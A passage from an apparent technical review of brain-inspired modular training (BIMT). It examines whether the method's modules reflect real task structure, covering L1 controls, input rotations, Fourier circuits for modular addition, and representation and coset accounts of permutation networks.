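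One of their tasks closely resembles the regression problem in BIMT's five-way ablation. The network had to compute four functions, each of a separate input, and then mix two of the results, in effect by taking their sum and difference. It kept all four signals apart until the last layer, where it mixed the two. The BIMT problem uses products instead of functions of one input, but it also calculates the parts separately before taking a sum and a difference. A pressure other than connection length can therefore produce this layout.

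In a simpler test, Qian and colleagues trained a linear network with 32 hidden neurons to copy four inputs to four outputs. An L1 penalty alone produced sparse wiring that they describe as non-modular, while a combined L1 and L2 penalty gave each input its own group of hidden neurons. This seems to support Liu and colleagues' claim that L1 makes networks sparse but not modular.

But as in the earlier example with two inputs, the exact solution with the lowest L1 penalty sends each input through its own hidden neuron. This network consists of four separate chains and 28 idle neurons. If training came close to this solution, Qian and colleagues may have judged the network "non-modular" partly because their method groups hidden neurons with similar incoming connections, and idle neurons have none to compare. In deeper networks, they found that the sparsity from L1 made their measure unstable.

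The number of training examples their method needed before modules appeared grew exponentially with the number of separate inputs. They argue that any learner flexible enough to fit tasks without modules faces this problem, because it must learn from the data which inputs do not affect which outputs. If so, BIMT would face it too.

### Neurons that learn their positions

The best evidence that distance adds something comes from the spiking networks of Mészáros and colleagues. As the penalty got stronger, modularity kept rising only when the penalty depended on distance. In these networks, signals take longer to travel between neurons that are further apart, and gradient descent moves the neurons so that signals arrive at useful times. Distance is therefore useful as well as penalized, which keeps the neurons from collapsing into one place.

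One study compared three kinds of network. In the first, the neurons had no positions and training set the delay of each connection freely. In the second, the neurons had positions but the penalty was plain L1. In the third, the neurons had positions and the penalty also depended on distance. Positions alone cannot explain the difference in modularity between the second and third networks, since both had them.

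Mészáros and colleagues also avoided the most obvious mismatch in the BIMT comparison by dividing every distance by the average distance in the network. A connection of average length faced the same penalty as under plain L1, and the penalty on other connections rose or fell in proportion to their length. Their result therefore did not come just from penalizing every weight more heavily.

The match is still incomplete. Training with the distance penalty moves weight to short connections, where the penalty is below average, so the resulting network is penalized less than its plain L1 counterpart. This matters most at the strongest setting, where the networks trained with plain L1 no longer used the connections between their hidden neurons. Mészáros and colleagues could remove all of these connections without losing accuracy, so their modularity is not very informative. Modularity may have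 peaked under plain L1 partly because the penalty had made these connections useless, while the distance penalty had left some short ones in use.

The distance penalty has an effect of its own in these experiments, but some of it may come from sparing short connections rather than from organising them into modules. A strong penalty that spared an arbitrary set of connections might also have kept the network working.

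### A matched comparison

Matching λ or the average length is not enough, because the penalties act differently as the networks change. It would be better to match the networks that come out of training. Liu, Khona and colleagues took a step in this direction when they compared the trade-off between sparsity and performance in recurrent networks. For multilayer perceptrons, a full test could have the following steps:

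1. Train networks with plain L1 and with BIMT at many values of λ, using at least ten seeds for each.
2. Prune every network, and compare only those with about the same loss and the same number of remaining weights.
3. Apply the same swaps to the finished L1 networks, so that they have an equal chance to look tidy.
4. Measure how far each network's modularity exceeds that of its shuffled copies and, where the parts of the task are known, how much connection weight runs between them.

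A third group of networks would help explain any remaining difference. They would use the same set of lengths as BIMT, but assigned to connections at random and then held fixed. Some connections would still be penalized lightly and others heavily, with the same average, but the lightly penalized ones would no longer join neighbouring neurons. If these networks turned out as modular as BIMT's, the benefit would come from unequal penalties and not from geometry.

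The task used to compare BIMT with L1 should have two parts that share some information, because the methods would probably tie on a task with two independent halves. If BIMT kept the parts mostly separate more often than reordered L1 networks with the same loss and number of weights, the length penalty would have an effect that sparsity alone cannot produce.

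## Whether the modules come from tasks that were already separable

BIMT's clearest successes come from tasks that already had a modular structure. Liu and colleagues chose three formulas because their structure was known, trained a fully connected network on each, and checked whether the network's connections matched that structure.

| Formula | Known structure | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| (a) y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄), y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³ | The two outputs use different inputs | Two parts with no visible connection, one for x₂ and x₄ and one for x₁ and x₃ |
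| (b) y₁ = x₁², y₂ = x₁² + x₂², y₃ = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² | The outputs share the three squares | A hidden layer with three active neurons, one for each square |
| (c) y = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²) | The sum under the root has to come first | A hidden layer with one active neuron, which tracks that sum |

In all three cases, the wiring matches what someone who knew the formula would expect. But the numbers of active neurons in (b) and (c) are weaker evidence than they seem. A network with a single output can always send everything through one neuron near the end, since that neuron only has to carry the answer. A penalty on weights favours such a bottleneck because it leaves fewer connections to penalise. Likewise, three neurons are enough to carry any three outputs. Narrow layers would therefore be likely even for formulas with no interesting structure.

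The quantities the neurons carry are more informative. In (c), the bottleneck neuron's activation was highly correlated with the sum under the root, though the neuron could have carried the distance y itself. Liu and colleagues also found that the relation between this neuron's activation and the network's output closely followed a square root. In (b), the three neurons carried the separate squares, although they could have carried the three outputs.

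### How three neurons compute a square

Such small networks might seem unable to compute these formulas at all. Liu and colleagues therefore worked out how the surviving neurons do it. For formula (b), they give the approximation

x² ≈ 0.35σ[1.41σ(2.64x) + 1.99σ(−1.80x + 0.05)],

where σ is the SiLU activation function, σ(z) = z/(1 + e^−z). Two neurons receive x, one with a positive weight and one with a negative weight, and a third neuron combines their activations.

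This works because SiLU is curved near zero, where σ(z) is approximately z/2 + z²/4. The straight-line part of the first inner term is 1.41 × 2.64x/2, or about 1.86x. For the other inner term it is about −1.79x. These nearly cancel, while the two curved parts are both positive and add up. The outer neuron then adjusts the shape. Putting numbers into the formula gives a good fit across the whole range of inputs:

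| x | Formula's value | x² |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.97 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 1 |

The network for formula (a) uses a simpler approximation of x², −1.33x + 1.84σ(1.53x), which needs only one SiLU term besides a straight line. It gives 0.98 at x = 1 but only 0.83 at x = −1, where the true value is also 1. The approximation of the sine wave is also poor at the edge of the range, giving 0.30 at x = 1, where sin(πx) is 0. (The preprint labels this expression sin(x), but its values match sin(πx), the function in the task.) The network's wiring is simple, but it computes the formula only roughly, which is consistent with BIMT's higher loss on (a) than on the other two formulas.

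### Two moons

In the two-moons task, a network classifies points that form two interlocking crescents. The task has no obvious subtasks, so it is the closest of these experiments to a control, although Liu and colleagues did not design it as one.

The paper describes three phases of training. For the first 1,000 steps, the network mostly learns to fit the data. Between steps 1,000 and 3,000, it becomes sparser, but useful neurons still connect to the outputs for both classes. After that, only one class output keeps its connections. The network can lose the other output's connections because a choice between two classes depends only on the difference between their scores, so one score can stay fixed while the other varies.

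Six useful hidden neurons remained. Liu and colleagues then set the remaining weights to zero one at a time and redrew the boundary between the classes. Removing any one weight could cause points to be misclassified, so little was left to prune.

That is good evidence of sparsity, but not of modules. Liu and colleagues write that the network becomes "increasingly sparse and modular", but they don't identify separate parts in it, and its modularity score rose only slightly. It is reassuring that BIMT left a single piece where one makes sense. However, this test is easy to pass, because all the useful neurons lead to the same output and could not have formed completely separate networks.

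### What a clean split proves

Success on these formulas shows that BIMT can recover known parts, but it doesn't show that BIMT would find unknown parts or avoid dividing a task that has no separate parts.

The usual defence is that recovering a known answer is the normal first test of any discovery method. Developers of symbolic regression programs also generate data from known equations and check whether their program finds them. Liu's *Symbolic Regreesion?* mentions one such program, AI Feynman, as a case where structure simplifies the search for a formula. Its developers tested it on equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. A method that failed on formula (a) would not be worth trying on real data, so the defence is sound, but it justifies such tasks only as a first test.

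A complete split has the further advantage that the network's accuracy partly confirms it. If two parts of a pruned network share no connections and the network still predicts accurately, each output can be computed from its own part's inputs. This is a property of the data, regardless of who chose the task. If both outputs depended strongly on every input, BIMT could not split the network this way without a large rise in error.

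However, the check is limited by how closely the network fits the formula, so a network could show two separate parts even if the true outputs were slightly linked. Suppose y₁ in formula (a) also contained a small term, 0.05x₁. Leaving it out would add at most about 0.0008 to the squared error, while BIMT's average loss on this formula is 0.0074.

When a network is only partly divided, with groups of neurons that share some connections or branches that use the same inputs, it can predict perfectly even if the groups mean nothing. Most modules that researchers would hope to find in larger networks are like this, so control tasks without separable parts matter more there than for formula (a).

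### The structure depends on the coordinates

Liu and colleagues wrote out the two-moons network as a formula. Three of its four innermost SiLU terms use only the horizontal coordinate of the point, and the fourth uses only the vertical. Rotating the data by 45° would keep the crescents' shape and leave them just as easy to tell apart by eye, but each of these terms would then need both coordinates. A single weight of 1.44 would become two weights of about 1.02, which add up to 2.04, so the L1 penalty would be 41% higher.

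Without the penalty, such a rotation need not change the network's predictions, as Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*. If a network has a fully connected first layer and starting weights that favour no direction, and is trained with plain gradient descent, then rotating the inputs only rotates the first layer's weights. The sums entering that layer's activation functions stay the same, so the predictions do too.

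An L2 penalty preserves this symmetry because rotating a set of weights does not change the sum of their squares. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) points out that an L1 penalty preserves it when the inputs are only reordered, but not for rotations in general. BIMT's swaps can likewise undo a reordering of the inputs, but not a general rotation.

Adam, the optimizer in the BIMT experiments, also breaks the symmetry. But in the simple linear problems that Warmuth and colleagues analysed, it led away from sparse solutions. So the bias toward single inputs probably comes from the penalty.

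Rotating the inputs of the three formulas would change what a graph could show:

- In (a), rotating x₁ and x₂ by 45° would replace them with (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Both outputs would then need both of the new inputs, so the network could no longer fall into two separate parts.
- In (b), the third output has the same form in any rotated coordinates, because x₁² + x₂² + x₃² is the squared distance from the origin. On its own, it would give no reason to prefer the original three squares. Only the other two outputs single them out.
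- In (c), a rotation could make the network simpler. With u = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and v = (x₃ − x₄)/√2 as two of the new inputs, the formula becomes √(2u² + 2v²), and the other two inputs become irrelevant.

A BIMT graph therefore reflects both a function and the variables chosen to express it. BIMT would probably fail to separate formula (a) after the first rotation, even though the underlying relationship is just as simple. No published experiment appears to have tested this prediction.

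The check would take little effort, and researchers already use it on other methods. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* (2026) uses a test function whose ridges run parallel to the axes. That alignment would favour the methods being compared, so the evaluation includes a version with the ridges tilted by 45°.

### The nearest test of a rotation

Qian and colleagues ran a similar experiment with their activation-based penalty and their task of four unrelated functions, but first mixed two of the four inputs by rotating them 45°. The first layer then had three modules instead of four, because the two mixed inputs shared one. The later layers had four, so the network had separated the mixed inputs in the first layer.

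This suggests that a rotation doesn't fully hide the parts. If the network has enough layers, they may reappear in later ones, where a researcher who looked only at how the inputs connect would miss them. But BIMT's penalty differs in that it also discourages connecting each mixed input to two places, so training might produce some other compromise. A harder test would mix all the inputs at once.

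Ordinary networks can contain similar hidden divisions. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks. For two tasks that share no computation, they looked for two sets of neurons, one for each task, such that disabling a set would impair only its own task. In networks with tanh activations, which level off for large inputs, the score for this separation was 0.00. It rose to 0.37 when they used rotated combinations of neurons instead of individual neurons, and to 0.47 with more general linear combinations.

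These results support the idea that an ordinarily trained network can have functional parts even when its graph looks tangled. A penalty that lines those parts up with individual neurons could make them visible. However, Saha and colleagues had to specify the two tasks before they could search for the right combinations, so their method can confirm a suspected division more readily than it can find a new one.

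### Why a preference for the given variables can be right

Scientists usually record meaningful quantities, such as temperature and pressure, separately rather than in arbitrary mixtures, and many outcomes depend on only a few of the recorded variables. In such cases, a preference for the given coordinates helps.

Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, show how large the advantage can be in a simple setting. A learner has to predict yes-or-no labels from d inputs, only s of which matter, using n random examples. Any method that treats all rotations of the inputs alike has an excess error of at least the order of (d − 1)/n, while a simple method without this property can achieve one of the order of s log d/n. With 1,000 inputs of which three matter, and ignoring constant factors, these bounds are about 999/n and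 21/n.

This result concerns a single artificial neuron, and the better method gets its preference by writing each weight as a product of two numbers, without an L1 penalty. It still shows that no method can do equally well in every coordinate system and also take full advantage of a good one. If BIMT fails to find parts, then, the only reason may be that the variables were a poor choice. Pixels and the internal activations of language models are much less likely than physical measurements to be the right variables.

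### Equations and speech

*Brain-Inspired Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Markidis, 2024) applies BIMT to solving differential equations, which was not among the tasks BIMT's inventors chose. The networks take a time t as input and output a value, and the loss measures how badly the output violates the equation.

In one example, the second derivative of the solution must equal sin t + 4 sin 2t + 9 sin 3t + 16 sin 4t. The exact solution is −(sin t + sin 2t + sin 3t + sin 4t), a sum of four waves of equal height. Starting from two hidden layers of 21 neurons, BIMT produced a sparse network with an error of 0.023, compared with 0.0094 for a fully connected one. Markidis did not look for four branches in the sparse network, one for each wave, though that would have been natural. The building blocks came instead from networks trained on simpler equations, which Markidis combined into larger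 networks. The larger networks had lower test errors than fully connected networks with the same number of neurons, but Markidis chose the division into blocks.

The simpler equations happen to serve as a control, and they show that BIMT does not make every network sparse. The network needed one hidden neuron for the logistic equation, which describes growth that levels off, and three for an equation with sin t on the right-hand side. It stayed fully connected when that term was 16 sin 4t, which makes the solution a wave of the same height that oscillates four times as fast. Like two moons, though, these equations provide little evidence about false modules, because a network with one input and one output cannot split into separate networks.

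Evidence from other tasks without known parts is less reassuring. The modularity score kept rising as Mészáros and colleagues strengthened a distance penalty in networks trained on spoken digits. A connection cost also raised the score in the version of Clune and colleagues' retina task that had no natural parts.

### The experiments that are missing

No published BIMT experiment appears to have used a target deliberately made inseparable, or to have found unknown structure in scientific data that other methods then confirmed. In *Symbolic Regreesion?*, Liu names eight promising fields, including fluid mechanics, protein folding and economics, and invites collaborators, but reports no results. Liu and colleagues call for a rigorous definition of task modularity, which would make it clearer what counts as a target without parts.

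Even without a general definition, one useful control would be to keep the network and settings from formula (a) but replace both outputs with random smooth functions that depend strongly on all four inputs. If these networks also appeared to have two parts, the picture would not be good evidence of separable structure, nor would the score if it was close to the 0.581 that BIMT averaged on formula (a).

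A more informative version would add a term c × x₁x₂ to the first output of formula (a) and raise c gradually from zero. The outputs use separate inputs only at c = 0. Leaving the term out would add c²/9 to the squared error on that output, or about 0.004 at c = 0.2 and 0.11 at c = 1. Recording the value of c at which the two parts join would show how strong a link must be before BIMT reveals it. Repeating the experiment with plain L1 at the same loss would show whether the length penalty makes weak links easier or harder to see.

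## Modular addition and permutations: do the modules match the known circuits?

Researchers had already worked out by hand how ordinary networks solve two of the BIMT tasks, addition modulo 59 and the composition of permutations. If the modules that Liu and colleagues found match those circuits, this favours the hidden-structure reading. However, researchers disagree about the circuit for permutations.

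### Adding numbers as angles

In addition modulo 59, the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by 59, so 40 and 30 give 11. The numbers wrap around like the hours on a 59-hour clock. A network can represent each number as an angle and add the angles. A full turn brings an angle back to the same position, so the network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 59.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that small transformers do this at several frequencies at once. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/59. (Their own modulus was 113.) The algorithm has four steps:

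1. The embedding, a list of trainable numbers for each input, supplies the sine and cosine of the angles for a and b.
2. The middle layers multiply and combine these into the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b.
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59), which is 1 if c is correct and lower otherwise.
4. The network adds up these cosines over all its frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

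Their main network used five of the 56 possible frequencies. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in its output scores. Removing any one of the five raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still presents this as the algorithm that such networks learn.

A single frequency would be enough in principle, because 59 is prime and so only the correct answer gives a cosine of exactly 1. But the closest wrong answers score cos(2π/59), only about 0.006 less, so a tiny error elsewhere in the network could make one of them score higher. Adding other frequencies helps because different wrong answers score closest to the correct one at each frequency. These are off by 1 at frequency 1, but by 22 at frequency 8, because 8 × 22 is 1 less than a multiple of 59. The table shows the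 effect for three frequencies chosen for illustration.

| Frequencies in the sum | Lead of the correct answer over its closest rival |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 |
| 1 and 8 | 0.32 |
| 1, 8 and 20 | 0.83 |

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). In their model, the number of random frequencies needed for a comfortable lead grows only logarithmically with the modulus. For modulus 59, their formula implies that three random frequencies give a lead above 0.15 at least half the time. They also found that networks with trainable embeddings or more than one hidden layer learn few frequencies. The BIMT network has both, so one would expect few modules.

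### The three-part network

Liu and colleagues gave each of the 59 numbers an embedding of 32 trainable values and fed the embeddings of a and b into a network with two hidden layers. They trained it on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs. Training produced their tree with three roots, which they call modules A, B and C. When they plotted the embedding values that feed each module, the 59 numbers formed a circle for A, another circle for B, and a three-dimensional bow tie for C.

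The circles match the known circuit well, since a cosine and a sine at one frequency place the numbers on a circle. In earlier work, researchers had to apply a technique such as principal component analysis to the embeddings to see these circles. In the BIMT network, the circles line up with individual embedding neurons. Liu and colleagues think this alignment probably occurs because the L1 penalty also applies to the embeddings, so a network without neuron positions might well show it too.

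Neurons also group by frequency without BIMT. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in each of 433 of the 512 middle-layer neurons. When they grouped these neurons by frequency, each group's output weights carried only that group's frequency. An ordinary network therefore already has functional modules for this task, but finding them takes a Fourier transform. This is some of the best evidence that BIMT can expose a division that ordinary training leaves hidden.

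Module C's bow tie is harder to explain. If all three coordinates were waves at the same frequency, the points would lie on a flat ellipse, whatever the amplitude and phase of each wave. Module C must therefore contain at least two frequencies, or waves that are not pure sines and cosines. But the preprint's appendix describes the three embeddings as three different faithful representations of the group, which amounts to one frequency each. A Fourier transform of C's three coordinates would show which frequencies they contain.

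### Do the modules vote?

Liu and colleagues disabled one module at a time. Accuracy fell from 100% to 15.25% without module A, 29.33% without B and 33.67% without C. Random guessing would give 1.7%. They concluded that the modules work together in a way similar to majority voting for error correction.

The accuracies after a knockout are too low for literal majority voting, unless knocking out one module also disturbs the others. Suppose that each of the three modules votes for one answer and the network gives the answer that at least two of them support. For the network to be right every time, at most one module can be wrong on any pair of inputs, so the modules' error rates add up to at most 100%. After a knockout, the network can fail only where one of the two remaining modules is wrong. Each module remains in two of the three knockouts, so the three failure rates add up to at most 200%.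 Average accuracy after a knockout must then be at least 33% even if every tie goes to the wrong answer, and at least 67% if ties are broken at random. The reported figures average 26%.

In the Fourier account, each module instead gives a score to all 59 answers, and the network adds the scores. This fits better, but exact cosines would not produce the reported drops. If the network used frequencies 1, 8 and 20, the correct answer would still win after any one was removed, with a lead of 0.16 without 1, 0.06 without 8 and 0.32 without 20. The fall in accuracy therefore suggests that the modules' scores contain errors large enough to overturn the lead that any two of them provide. The unequal leads could also help explain why some knockouts did more damage than others. An accuracy of 15% to 34% is about what guessing among three to seven candidates would give, which is plausible if two modules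 narrow down the answer without determining it.

One likely source of error is that BIMT leaves few neurons in each module. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated what each neuron contributes if its activation function squares its input. The contribution contains the useful cosine and two unwanted terms that depend on the neuron's phase (the point at which its wave starts). If many neurons share a frequency and their phases are evenly spread, the unwanted terms cancel and the useful ones add up. They found this pattern in networks with 512 hidden neurons and call the process majority voting, so "voting" here means adding up scores. With the few neurons in a BIMT module, the cancellation may be incomplete.

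The same calculation makes the idea of error correction more concrete. It multiplies each neuron's contribution by cos²(πk(a − b)/59), which is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle for frequency k. For modulus 59, this factor is below a tenth of its maximum for about one pair in five. The affected pairs differ between frequencies, so one module can compensate for another's weak output.

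Whether the BIMT network has these blind spots depends on how it combines the two angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023), which Liu and Tegmark co-wrote, distinguishes two methods. The "clock" multiplies sines and cosines to get the angle of the sum, as in the algorithm above. The "pizza" averages the two points on the circle, which gives only a weak signal when the points are nearly opposite, because their average lies close to the centre. Both methods can occur in the same network. The BIMT experiments do not establish which one the modules use.

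Two measurements would test the voting account more directly. The first is each module's accuracy when it works alone. If the modules vote, this should average about two thirds or more, but if they add up scores, a single module could do much worse. The second is which wrong answers the network gives after a knockout. With frequencies 1 and 8 left, for example, the wrong answers should often be off by 7 or by 1, because those answers score well at both frequencies.

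### How much changes with the seed

The BIMT graph for modular addition is very sensitive to its starting weights. Liu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ to the initial parameters and retrained the network. The modules stayed mostly in the same positions, but the connections from the second hidden layer to the output changed considerably. They conjecture that training has many branching points where a small disturbance can lead to a different solution. Neuron swaps may contribute to this sensitivity. Two neurons either swap places or they don't, so a tiny difference in the connection penalty can determine which neuron moves, and the move changes the later penalties on all of its weights.

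Different random seeds produced more varied graphs, though all were trees. The number of modules was usually odd, which Liu and colleagues take as support for majority voting. This is weak evidence, because an odd number of voters guarantees no ties only when there are two options. This task has 59, and the network compares continuous scores that almost never tie.

In many places, three neurons in the first hidden layer also feed one neuron in the second. In the analysis of He and colleagues, at least three equally strong neurons are needed for their phases to cancel both unwanted terms. The match may be a coincidence, because their network has only one hidden layer, but anyone with the trained weights could check whether the three neurons' phases are evenly spaced.

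Some variation between seeds is normal for this task and has nothing to do with BIMT. He and colleagues showed that the frequencies in a neuron's initial weights compete during training. The winning frequency usually starts out strong, with its phases in the two layers already close to the right relation, so different starting weights lead to different frequencies. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found that networks trained on algebraic tasks follow the same principles but vary in which components they learn and in what order, and concluded that interpreting a single network is not enough.

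Networks with different frequencies may also be more similar than they appear. The number a at frequency 8 has the same angle as the number 8a at frequency 1, so relabelling the inputs turns one frequency into another. McCracken and colleagues relabelled inputs in this way to compare neurons from three kinds of network trained on addition modulo 59, and found that the neurons looked alike. For this task, their method supplies part of the theory of equivalence that Liu and colleagues called for. Relabelling would not explain the changes after noise of 10⁻⁶ if the frequencies stayed the same.

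### Permutations as matrices

The second task uses the 24 permutations of four objects, which are the ways to rearrange them. The network receives two permutations and must output the single permutation equivalent to applying one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order can matter. For example, swapping the first two objects and then the middle two gives a different result from making the same swaps in reverse order.

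A representation assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. A simple example is the sign, a 1×1 matrix that is +1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others. The product of two signs is the sign of the combined permutation. A larger example uses a regular tetrahedron with its corners numbered 1 to 4. Each permutation of the corners corresponds to one rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron, which a 3×3 matrix describes.

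A representation is irreducible if no change of coordinates splits all its matrices into the same smaller blocks. The permutations of four objects have five irreducible representations, two of size 1×1, one of size 2×2 and two of size 3×3. Their matrices have 1 + 1 + 4 + 9 + 9 = 24 entries in total, which equals the number of permutations. For modular addition, each frequency corresponds to one irreducible representation, so the Fourier algorithm is a special case of a more general algorithm.

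Chughtai and colleagues proposed this general algorithm. The embeddings hold the matrices of the two inputs, the hidden layer multiplies them, and the output weights multiply the product by the inverse of each candidate's matrix. The candidate's score is the trace of the result (the sum of its diagonal entries). With the tetrahedron's matrices, the correct answer scores 3, answers that differ from it by one swap score 1, and all others score 0 or −1. If the network also adds the product of the signs, the correct answer scores 4 and the next-best scores 1. Adding the sign therefore increases the correct answer's lead from 2 to 3 and requires only one extra number per permutation.

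### Nine neurons and a 3×3 matrix

After BIMT training, nine embedding neurons remained active. Liu and colleagues write that this agrees "exactly" with Chughtai and colleagues' theory, because a 3×3 matrix has nine entries. But one of the nine, neuron 22, encodes the sign of the permutation, which is not part of any 3×3 irreducible representation.

We can check this by multiplying the sign of each permutation by the same entry of its tetrahedron matrix and adding up the 24 products. If the total is zero for every entry, the sign is orthogonal to the entries, and no combination of them can reproduce any part of it. Each entry is a weighted sum of yes-or-no facts such as "object 2 moves to place 3". Each fact is true of six permutations, three even and three odd, so the signs cancel and the total is zero. The second 3×3 representation consists of the tetrahedron matrices multiplied by the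 sign. Multiplying by the sign again gives back the tetrahedron matrices, and each of their entries also adds up to zero over the 24 permutations.

The nine entries of a 3×3 irreducible representation are independent, so a network needs ten neurons to hold them all separately along with the sign. The BIMT network has only nine, one for the sign and eight others. The network of Chughtai and colleagues for permutations of five objects did match the expected count. It learned a 4×4 representation and the sign, and its embedding had 16 + 1 = 17 independent dimensions. The count alone proves little about the BIMT network, which might still use a 3×3 representation because it may not need every entry.

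An appendix to the preprint tests the match more directly. Liu and colleagues looked for the linear combination of the tetrahedron's matrix entries that came closest to the nine neurons' values. The best fit left a relative squared error of 0.56. This is a poor result, because each neuron's embedding is a list of 24 numbers and nine independent entries can account for nine of the 24 dimensions, so even random values would have an expected error of 15/24, or about 0.63. The sign neuron explains part of the misfit, since none of it can be fitted. But if all nine neurons had the same overall size, the other eight would still have an average error of about 0.5. Liu and colleagues add that 100 random starts gave the same minimum. Any working optimiser would find the same minimum each time, because the problem reduces to ordinary least squares, which has a single best value.

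They conclude that "at least some extent of non-linearity is at play". That does not follow, because linear combinations of the entries of all five irreducible representations can reproduce any list of 24 numbers exactly. The error shows that the embedding draws on more than the one representation they tried, perhaps on the second 3×3 representation, for instance.

In the same appendix, Liu and colleagues argue that probably no single representation could be as sparse as the learned embedding. They measure sparsity by an effective number of non-zero entries, which is about 80 for the learned embedding and about 108, 120 and 153 for three versions of the tetrahedron's matrices. However, the numbers for the matrices depend on the coordinates. If the tetrahedron's corners are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), every matrix only exchanges axes and flips signs, so it has three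 non-zero entries, all 1 or −1. That makes 72 in total, so one 3×3 representation can be sparser than the embedding BIMT found.

In these coordinates, each matrix entry is +1 for four permutations, −1 for another four and 0 for the remaining sixteen. The second 3×3 representation follows the same pattern. The active neurons look similar. According to Liu and colleagues, every active neuron except the sign neuron is non-zero for only some permutations, where its normalized value is close to 1 or −1. One of them is +1 on a set of four permutations and −1 on another set of four. Applying a cyclic shift of all four objects to every permutation in either set gives the same set. An entry of the second 3×3 representation can have exactly this pattern.

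Several of the eight neurons may therefore be single entries from one or both of the 3×3 representations, in the coordinates that an L1 penalty would favour. The embedding would then be closer to the representation account than the paper's own fit suggests. Measuring how much of each neuron belongs to each of the five representations could check this.

### Cosets

The sets of four permutations also fit a rival explanation. A subgroup is a set of permutations in which combining any two gives another in the set, such as the six that leave object 4 in fourth place. Combining each member of a subgroup with one further permutation gives a coset, such as the six that put object 4 in first place. Liu and colleagues noticed that the active neurons other than the sign neuron correspond to subgroups or cosets, but presented this as support for the representation account.

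In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) later argued that cosets are the real mechanism. They trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six, using the same architecture as Chughtai and colleagues. For more than 99% of the neurons, the input varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than across all permutations. For most of these neurons, the input was almost constant within each coset.

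In Stander and colleagues' account, a typical neuron adds two numbers, one for each permutation being combined, and each number depends only on that permutation's coset. The two numbers cancel exactly when the combined permutation puts a certain object in a certain place, so if the neuron fires, the network can rule out that placement. Five objects and five places give 25 possible placements, and ruling out the wrong ones is enough to identify the answer. A single neuron misses some cases because ReLU turns negative totals into zero. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell, which makes sense if the neurons detect whether two numbers cancel.

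Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks store or multiply representation matrices other than the sign. But every network they trained had at least two sign neurons, so the sign neuron in the BIMT network is not an accident of one run or an artefact of the length penalty.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed how both accounts can be right about the same neuron. When a permutation moves the corners of the tetrahedron, the position of one corner along a fixed direction is a combination of entries of a 3×3 matrix, as the representation account requires. That position also depends only on where the corner went, so it is the same for all six permutations that send the corner there, and those six form a coset. Wu and colleagues proved that an embedding function with both properties must have this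 form, and they extracted a tetrahedron from the weights of a network trained on permutations of four objects.

They also measured how complete their explanation was. For each of 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects, they built an idealised network that followed the explanation exactly, then calculated whether the real network was close enough to it to give the same answer. This guaranteed near-100% accuracy for about half the networks but gave no guarantee for the rest. A similar calculation based on cosets alone gave no guarantee for any of them. So even on this well-studied task, researchers can fully account for only about half the networks.

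### Which parts of the picture hold up

In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed a network with one hidden layer and a squaring activation function. They proved that, for any finite group, each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation and its complex conjugate. The neuron's weights also take a simple form consistent with the description by Wu and colleagues. BIMT differs in using two hidden layers and a weight penalty, but if the result carries over, the neurons in a modular addition network should divide by frequency. The circles in modules A and B agree with this, which is a reason to think the visible separation may be a feature of the task.

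The modules "vote" only in the loose sense that their scores add up. The knockouts show that all three modules matter, but they are weak evidence for any particular mechanism, because interventions are better at ruling out explanations than at confirming them. Stander and colleagues had used interventions to support the coset account. Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network where that account could not be true, and the results still appeared to support it.

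For permutations, the later work confirms the sign neuron and the cosets but not the argument from the number nine. The cosets are the best evidence in these experiments that BIMT is useful. A sparse picture led Liu and colleagues to notice a pattern that was missing from the leading explanation at the time, months before other researchers built a new explanation around it.

These results do not show that the length penalty was necessary. Other researchers found frequencies, signs and cosets in networks without neuron positions, and plain L1 produces much of BIMT's rise in the modularity score on both tasks. Liu and colleagues trained L1 networks on both tasks but did not publish the networks' embeddings or knockouts, so it is unknown whether the same circles and cosets would have been as easy to see in them.

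## Whether each module does its own job: tests on game-playing agents

In the modular addition network, disabling any of the three modules damaged the same ability, because all three contributed to the same answer. Testing whether modules have separate jobs requires a task that calls for at least two abilities. Saha and colleagues explain that the usual standard in neuroscience is a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. A dissociation in only one direction is weaker evidence, since the impaired function may just be the more fragile of the two.

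Soligo and colleagues tested modules this way on agents that play small grid games. Their study appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025 and seems to be the most thorough follow-up to BIMT so far.

### The games and the networks

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards. Training makes actions that lead to more reward more likely. The agent's policy is the network that turns its observations into a probability for each action. The agent's return is the total reward it collects.

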